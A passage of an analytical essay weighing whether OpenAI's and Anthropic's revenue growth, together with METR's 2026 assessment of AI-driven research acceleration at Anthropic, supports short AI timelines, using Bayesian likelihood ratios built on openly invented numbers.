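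Output grows so fast in GATE because automating part of the work has a large effect. The remaining tasks still hold the economy back, but people whose tasks AI takes over can move to them. A parameter *ρ* sets how badly a shortage of one kind of work limits the rest, and its default value is –0.65. In the standard formula for combining tasks in this way, if AI does a share *f* of tasks at almost no cost and people move to the others, the total supply of labour grows by a factor of:

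(1 − *f*)^(1/*ρ* − 1)

Automating 30% of tasks raises effective labor input 2.5-fold, and automating half raises it 5.8-fold. If displaced workers can't move to other tasks, the factors are 1.7 and 2.9. Output rises by less, because it also depends on capital and natural resources. In GATE's default results, economic growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires AI to be able to do roughly 50 to 70% of tasks.

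Potlogea and Ho also tested a more cautious version of the model, in which investors don't know how much work AI will be able to automate, AI developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers can't change tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. The first two changes reduced initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than companies spend.

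Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why real investment is so much lower, but they think it is at least some evidence that the world is investing too little. Amodei's argument suggests that part of the reason is that a company may go bankrupt if it invests a year too early, while a planner would lose some consumption. GATE also omits the need for training data and assumes AI will eventually be able to do every task without robots, which makes automation look easier. On the other hand, it leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which would make growth faster.

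GATE can't forecast any company's revenue because it doesn't model companies or prices, which the accompanying paper, *GATE* (2025), lists among its limitations. For a rough figure, suppose AI companies receive a tenth of the extra output as revenue. Growth of 23% instead of 3% would add about $24 trillion to today's output in one year, which implies $2.4 trillion of revenue. Growth of 12% would imply about $1.1 trillion. Growth this fast would therefore show up in AI revenue fairly quickly, unless competition reduced the companies' share to almost nothing.

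### Erdil's case for long timelines

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used revenue to argue for a much later date. He expected AI to take about 20 years to automate all work that people can do remotely, and gave about a 30% chance that this would happen within ten.

Erdil first estimated how much revenue full automation would bring. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the world total would be about $30 trillion if pay for these jobs were the same share of output everywhere. He reduced this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

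He then extrapolated Nvidia's revenue, because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to the whole industry. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. That revenue would have to double between seven and eight times to reach $20 trillion, which would take seven to eight years at its past growth rate.

Erdil didn't expect that growth rate to last. Since early 2023, Nvidia had been adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, so its percentage growth was falling. If it kept adding the same amount, it would need about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. He thought this far too pessimistic and chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years and the third takes two. Seven doublings take 26 years, or a little under 20 if the first takes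 nine months.

He used the internet as a precedent. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Over the next 25 years, it doubled at most twice more, adjusted for inflation.

Automated research could make growth speed up instead of slowing down, but Erdil doubted that AI could improve itself quickly through software alone. He argued that a researcher's job is messier than writing code, and that better software also requires experiments, which use compute and data that AI researchers can't produce by reasoning alone. He gave a 10% chance that, within ten years, software progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the supply of compute no more than doubled. He expected AI to speed up economic growth eventually, but only after it had automated much of the economy.

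This is where he disagrees most with AI 2027. If AI can automate research long before it can do most other jobs, past revenue gives little warning of what comes next. If research is about as hard to automate as other remote work, AI companies should be earning trillions of dollars by the time they automate it.

Erdil also pointed out that AI revenue per H100-equivalent chip was only about $10,000 a year and hadn't grown since ChatGPT's release. Total revenue had grown because companies had bought more chips. This seems to have remained true of the industry through 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of that year, when the generative AI industry's run rate was roughly $100 billion. That is about $6,000 per chip, although this figure and Erdil's may be based on different ways of counting chips. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute,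 however, rose 3.7-fold in the year to mid-2026.

### Early saturation or years of fast growth?

Someone with long timelines could expect AI revenue to level off soon. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to America's output over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho. If the same were true of the whole world, the gain would be less than $2.4 trillion a year. If AI companies kept a tenth of it, the industry's revenue would stay below $240 billion, not far above its level in August 2026. Anyone who accepts both Acemoglu's estimate and the one-tenth share should therefore expect growth to end almost immediately. Someone who accepts the estimate but expects much more growth would have to assume that AI companies keep a larger share or that customers are wasting money.

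In the gentler, normal slowdown that You and Bye describe, AI would become one of the world's largest industries but would still earn far less than employers pay their staff.

Others with long timelines could expect fast growth for many more years from AI that is very useful but can't replace most workers. Erdil designed his slowdown for Nvidia's revenue, but it can also be applied to OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose their revenue reaches $150 billion at the end of 2026 and at first doubles in eight and a half months, about their pace since August. If each doubling then takes 1.4 times as long as the last, their revenue reaches $1.6 trillion at the end of 2030 and $20 trillion in late 2045. In 2025, Erdil forecast full automation of remote work in about 2045. The revenue growth of 2026 is compatible with that date if growth slows as he described.

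The table gives OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate at the end of each year. The figure for 2025 is the actual one, and 2026 assumes $150 billion. The later figures illustrate each view and rest on these assumptions:

- **Tripling, then a jump:** AI automates research around the end of 2027. Revenue triples that year and at least triples each year afterwards.
- **Compute kept for research:** Revenue stays flat in 2027. In 2028 the companies release their best models and give customers back their former share of compute, which has by then grown ninefold.
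- **Investors pay:** AI automates research by 2028, but slow adoption holds revenue growth to twofold a year.
- **Early saturation:** Growth falls to twofold in 2027, 1.5-fold in 2028 and 1.25-fold after that.
- **Useful but limited AI:** Growth slows in the way Erdil described.

| View | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines: tripling, then a jump | $30 billion | $150 billion | $450 billion | Over $1.4 trillion | Over $4 trillion | Over $12 trillion |
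| Short timelines: compute kept for research | $30 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion | About $1.4 trillion | Over $4 trillion | Over $12 trillion |
| Short timelines: investors pay | $30 billion | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion | $1.2 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| Long timelines: early saturation | $30 billion | $150 billion | $300 billion | $450 billion | $560 billion | $700 billion |
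| Long timelines: useful but limited AI | $30 billion | $150 billion | $370 billion | $690 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Do short and long timelines diverge? | No | No | No, the ranges overlap | Only if revenue has jumped | Only if revenue has jumped | Yes, but narrowly if adoption is slow |

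## Does the growth so far favour short timelines?

The growth so far slightly favours short timelines. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate grew 4.7-fold in 2025. With plausible but invented inputs, that growth would raise a 20% belief in short timelines to about 32%. Many people with long timelines also expected fast growth, so it should change their minds much less. AI 2027 lengthened its timelines during 2025, when revenue was slightly ahead of its scenario, then shortened them sharply in November 2026, when revenue growth was slowing.

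### Working out a likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how many times more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another. To use it, state a belief as odds and multiply:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A 20% probability of short timelines is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4. If the revenue figures were twice as probable under short timelines as under long ones, the odds would double to 2 to 4, a probability of about 33%. If the figures were equally probable under both, the probability would stay at 20%, however high the revenue was.

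Growth can take any value, so each view needs a range of expectations. In this example, which uses invented numbers, people with short timelines expect revenue to grow 3.5-fold in a year, and people with long timelines expect 2.5-fold. Each expectation is a bell curve in the natural logarithm of growth, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This gives about a two-thirds chance that growth will be within a factor of 1.65 of the central figure, which is 2.1-fold to 5.8-fold for short timelines and 1.5-fold to 4.1-fold for long timelines.

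Write *x* for the growth that actually happened and *m* for the midpoint of the two central logarithms, which is 1.085. Then:

likelihood ratio = exp[(ln *x* − *m*) × (ln 3.5 − ln 2.5) / 0.5²]

For growth of 4.7-fold, the ratio is exp(0.463 × 0.336 / 0.25) = exp(0.62), or about 1.9. This raises the odds of short timelines from 0.25 to 0.47, and the belief in them from 20% to 32%. Growth of just under threefold would give a ratio of 1, and slower growth would favour long timelines.

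The table keeps the observed growth at 4.7-fold and the starting belief at 20%, and varies what each side expected.

| Short timelines expect | Long timelines expect | Spread | Likelihood ratio | 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 0.5 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 3.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 11 | 74% |
| 3.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.0 | 1.2 | 23% |
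| 3.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 0.25 | 12 | 75% |
| 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% |

A narrow spread makes the evidence look more decisive than forecasters' accuracy justifies, because too many of their ranges for 2025 revenue in the AI Digest survey missed the actual figure. The last row represents the view that a company close to automating research would keep its compute for that work and sell less. On that view, fast sales growth counts against short timelines.

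Real forecasts may differ by less than the invented ones. Among those who forecast 2025 revenue on Metaculus, the Harvard students' median implies growth of about 2.8-fold and the public's about 2.5-fold. If the students had shorter timelines, which is only a guess, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3 and the 20% belief in short timelines would rise to about 24%.

A second fast year would add less evidence for short timelines than it appears to. The combined run rate could grow about fivefold in 2026, which would give a likelihood ratio of 2.0 on the original inputs. Multiplying the two years' ratios gives 3.8, enough to raise a 20% belief in short timelines to 49%, but this treats the two years as independent. If the same thing made both years unusual, such as underestimated demand for coding agents, the second year adds almost nothing and the belief ends up at about 33%.

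### Useful AI or automated research?

People with long timelines may expect either early saturation, with revenue soon levelling off, or useful but limited AI that keeps selling well. To see how 4.7-fold growth affects the probability of each view, suppose, with numbers that are also invented, that we start with 20% on short timelines, 40% on early saturation and 40% on useful but limited AI. Suppose also that early saturation predicts 1.8-fold growth and the other two predict 3.5-fold, all with a spread of 0.5.

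| View | Growth expected | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 3.5-fold | 20% | 30% |
| Long timelines, early saturation | 1.8-fold | 40% | 11% |
| Long timelines, useful but limited AI | 3.5-fold | 40% | 59% |

The revenue growth nearly eliminates early saturation, but it doesn't favour short timelines over useful but limited AI. Short timelines gain 10 percentage points and useful but limited AI gains 19, which leaves useful but limited AI twice as likely as short timelines, as it was before the growth.

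This is probably close to the truth. Revenue of over $100 billion a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses have little use for AI, but it is consistent with Erdil's view that AI will automate a growing share of ordinary work long before it can run a research programme.

### Growth that sped up

Revenue is better evidence for short timelines than this example suggests if people with short timelines expected something about the growth that others didn't. The acceleration may be one such thing. Growth nearly always slows at large companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 4.4-fold in the first ten months of 2026. Someone who thought of AI as ordinary software would have expected those multiples to fall.

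The kind of product customers bought also matters for timelines. Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from agents that do programming work, which is also a large part of AI research. The same revenue from a better chatbot would have little to do with automating research. AI 2027 predicted that in 2025 coding and research agents would begin to change their professions, while general-purpose assistants would struggle to find users. AI Futures Project judged both predictions broadly right, noting that use of Claude Code had grown more than tenfold in three months.

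Neither point is very strong. The acceleration came mostly from one company over about half a year. In the original example, OpenAI's 3.3-fold growth in 2025 gives a ratio of only 1.2, while Anthropic's ninefold growth gives 4.5. OpenAI has the longer record, but anyone choosing between the two companies after seeing the results could reach the conclusion they wanted. Anthropic had also already been growing about tenfold a year, so even people with long timelines should have expected it to grow fast.

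AI 2027's revenue path is even less useful as a test of short timelines, because it only extended OpenAI's existing trend of revenue tripling each year, and people with long timelines could have done the same.

The success of coding agents has a similar weakness as evidence for short timelines, because people with long timelines also tend to expect AI to automate programming early. Programs are easy to test, companies have plenty of code to train on, and programmers adopt new tools quickly. The two camps disagree about whether AI that writes code well will soon be able to choose good experiments and interpret the results.

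### Shouldn't AI that replaces workers earn trillions?

Dwarkesh Patel argues that today's models can't replace staff, because employers would quickly adopt any that could. His argument is about the level of revenue, not its growth. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of about $131 billion in October 2026 was less than 0.3% of the more than $50 trillion that employers pay people each year. Even if AI companies received only a tenth of the value of the work they automated, that work would be worth less than 3% of what employers pay.

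Amodei's reply, that companies are slow to adopt anything new, accounts for some of the gap, but it hardly applies to Anthropic, itself a large employer. Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether to buy Claude, it has early access to the best versions, and its staff know better than anyone how to use them. Researchers from METR, who spent much of the autumn there, heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than working alone. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

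So Patel seems to be right about current models, but it doesn't follow that timelines are long. Short-timeline scenarios also have AI companies earning far less than the world's wages until shortly before AI automates research, so low revenue today is about equally likely on both views. The gap could also close quickly. A tenth of $50 trillion is $5 trillion, 38 times the October run rate. Revenue would reach that in 3.3 years if it tripled every year, and in 2.4 years if it kept growing 4.7-fold every year.

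Both sides can explain current revenue fairly easily. Patel's argument will be easier to test later. If AI companies announce in 2028 that their models can do any office job, and their revenue is still a few hundred billion dollars in 2031, slow adoption will be a weak explanation.

### What AI 2027's authors did

The AI 2027 team watches revenue closely and knows the arguments on both sides, so the changes in its forecasts are a rough guide to how much revenue matters to people with short timelines.

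The AI 2027 team expected automated research later than 2027 even when they published the scenario, and their forecasts moved later still during 2025. At the end of December, Kokotajlo's forecast was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The project's new model put superintelligence in 2034. Yet OpenAI's revenue tripled in 2025 and slightly exceeded the scenario's figure.

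In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, and the transition runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it put the transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

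The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged the individual predictions. A simple average gave 75%, and the median was 84%. But 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the authors averaged within each category first to keep compute from dominating the result. Revenue was ahead of schedule under any of these methods, but it didn't make up for the categories that were behind, above all how much AI was speeding up AI research.

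At that point the evidence on research speed was poor. A randomised trial by METR had found that AI tools from early 2025 made open-source programmers slower. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding, but the authors thought the speed-up for research as a whole was much smaller, because faster coding doesn't make experiments run faster.

Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding then moved from 2029 in February to November 2027 in August. The August update from the AI Futures Project described recent changes as slight, so most of the move had probably come by April. Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast that spring, so revenue may have influenced him. But coding agents were also improving quickly, and the forecasters only added revenue to their model in August. The February and August dates are also not quite comparable. Before August, the forecasters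 hadn't agreed on whether their dates should allow for governments slowing AI down. Since then, their forecasts have assumed that nobody slows it down.

The largest change came in November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and that everyone who wrote the update now thought such a system would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was a report from METR.

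OpenAI's revenue was flat that month, and the two companies' combined revenue had been growing more slowly since August. So the authors twice moved their dates in the opposite direction from what revenue implied, because they thought they had better evidence about the speed of research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models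 About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three of the models had finished training between July and October 2026 and weren't on sale, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had published a lower estimate, 1.7, because it left out the newest unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

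METR also considered the interviews and internal data in its overall judgement. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said they wouldn't be surprised if it was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The cause of the change is less clear. METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply increased its training compute faster than before. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and less in late 2025. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR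 treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a speed-up for one person isn't the same as a speed-up for the company.

A doubling of total progress implies a more than twofold speed-up in the research itself. Suppose, to take an invented split, that growth in compute supplied half of the earlier progress and better software the other half. If compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. If AI were responsible for 80% of that acceleration, AI alone would have made software progress 2.6 times as fast. AI 2027 has a speed-up of 1.9 times at the end of 2026. This probably helps explain why Lifland and his colleagues concluded that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of their scenario.

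The acceleration that METR found began in October 2025, and Anthropic's revenue began to accelerate at almost the same time. Its quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% at the end of that year to 132% in early 2026. Better coding agents could explain both, since Anthropic's researchers use much the same products as its customers. If so, revenue was an early sign of a change that mattered for research. But in the summer of 2026 revenue growth fell back to 47% a quarter, while METR saw no comparable slowdown in the models. The unreleased models explain part of this difference, because customers couldn't yet pay for them.

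### How much can one redacted report prove?

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said this evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and admitted that removing it made METR's work harder to check. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report left out too much. Critics also doubt that METR can act as an independent check on a company whose permission it needs for access.

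The results that Anthropic did let METR publish are less certain than the headline suggests. Reasonable choices in the analysis give an acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic trains its models less specifically for benchmarks than its rivals do.

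Months earlier, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had raised a similar doubt about Anthropic's rapid gains in the spring. He noted that the company had been behind on the index and may just have caught up. He also suggested that it had made one unusually large increase in training compute, which it couldn't repeat. METR's access to the compute records makes the compute explanation less likely. The catch-up explanation is harder to dismiss, though judging by the three newer models, the gains continued after Anthropic had caught up.

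These doubts matter because even a small chance of a misleading result greatly weakens the evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance. If that is the probability under short timelines, and the probability under long ones is 0.4% (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio is 10, which would raise a 20% belief in short timelines to 71%. But METR might have got such a result even if nothing unusual was happening, because of quirks in the benchmarks or in the choice of models. If there is a 5% chance of that on either view, the probabilities become 8.8% and 5.4%, the ratio falls to 1.6, and the belief rises only to 29%. With a 1% chance, it would rise to 47%.

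Trust in METR therefore matters more than the exact size of the acceleration. By contrast, there is little doubt that Anthropic's revenue growth was real, because auditors have checked its annual accounts. But that growth would have been fairly likely on either view, so it does little to favour short timelines.

Later evidence includes METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published on the same day as the main assessment and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. The threshold is reached when AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't think it had reached that point. Two weeks after the review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,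 2026) added results from METR's tests of public models. These results are less revealing than Anthropic's internal data, but outsiders can test the same models.

Mowshowitz accepts METR's finding but thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and says that anyone who learned of the acceleration from METR hadn't been listening to the companies. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If well-informed people were that far off, their new forecasts may be far off too, in either direction.

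Naam makes the most direct challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is much messier. According to Naam, data from OpenAI and Google show their AI systems handling much shorter tasks in daily use than the famous trend lines imply. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. METR concedes part of this, since its estimate covers well-specified tasks and it is less sure about other tasks. But Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, so both he and METR could be right about the companies they studied.

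Customers pay for help with messy work, so revenue should be relevant evidence in this dispute. Anthropic's weak third quarter fits Naam's view that progress on tests isn't fully carrying over to real jobs. But competition, price cuts and the wait for new models could explain it just as well, and the company's sales picked up again in October. Revenue from the unreleased models will be better evidence once they go on sale. If they are as far ahead as METR's index implies but customers hardly spend more on them, Naam's explanation will look much stronger.
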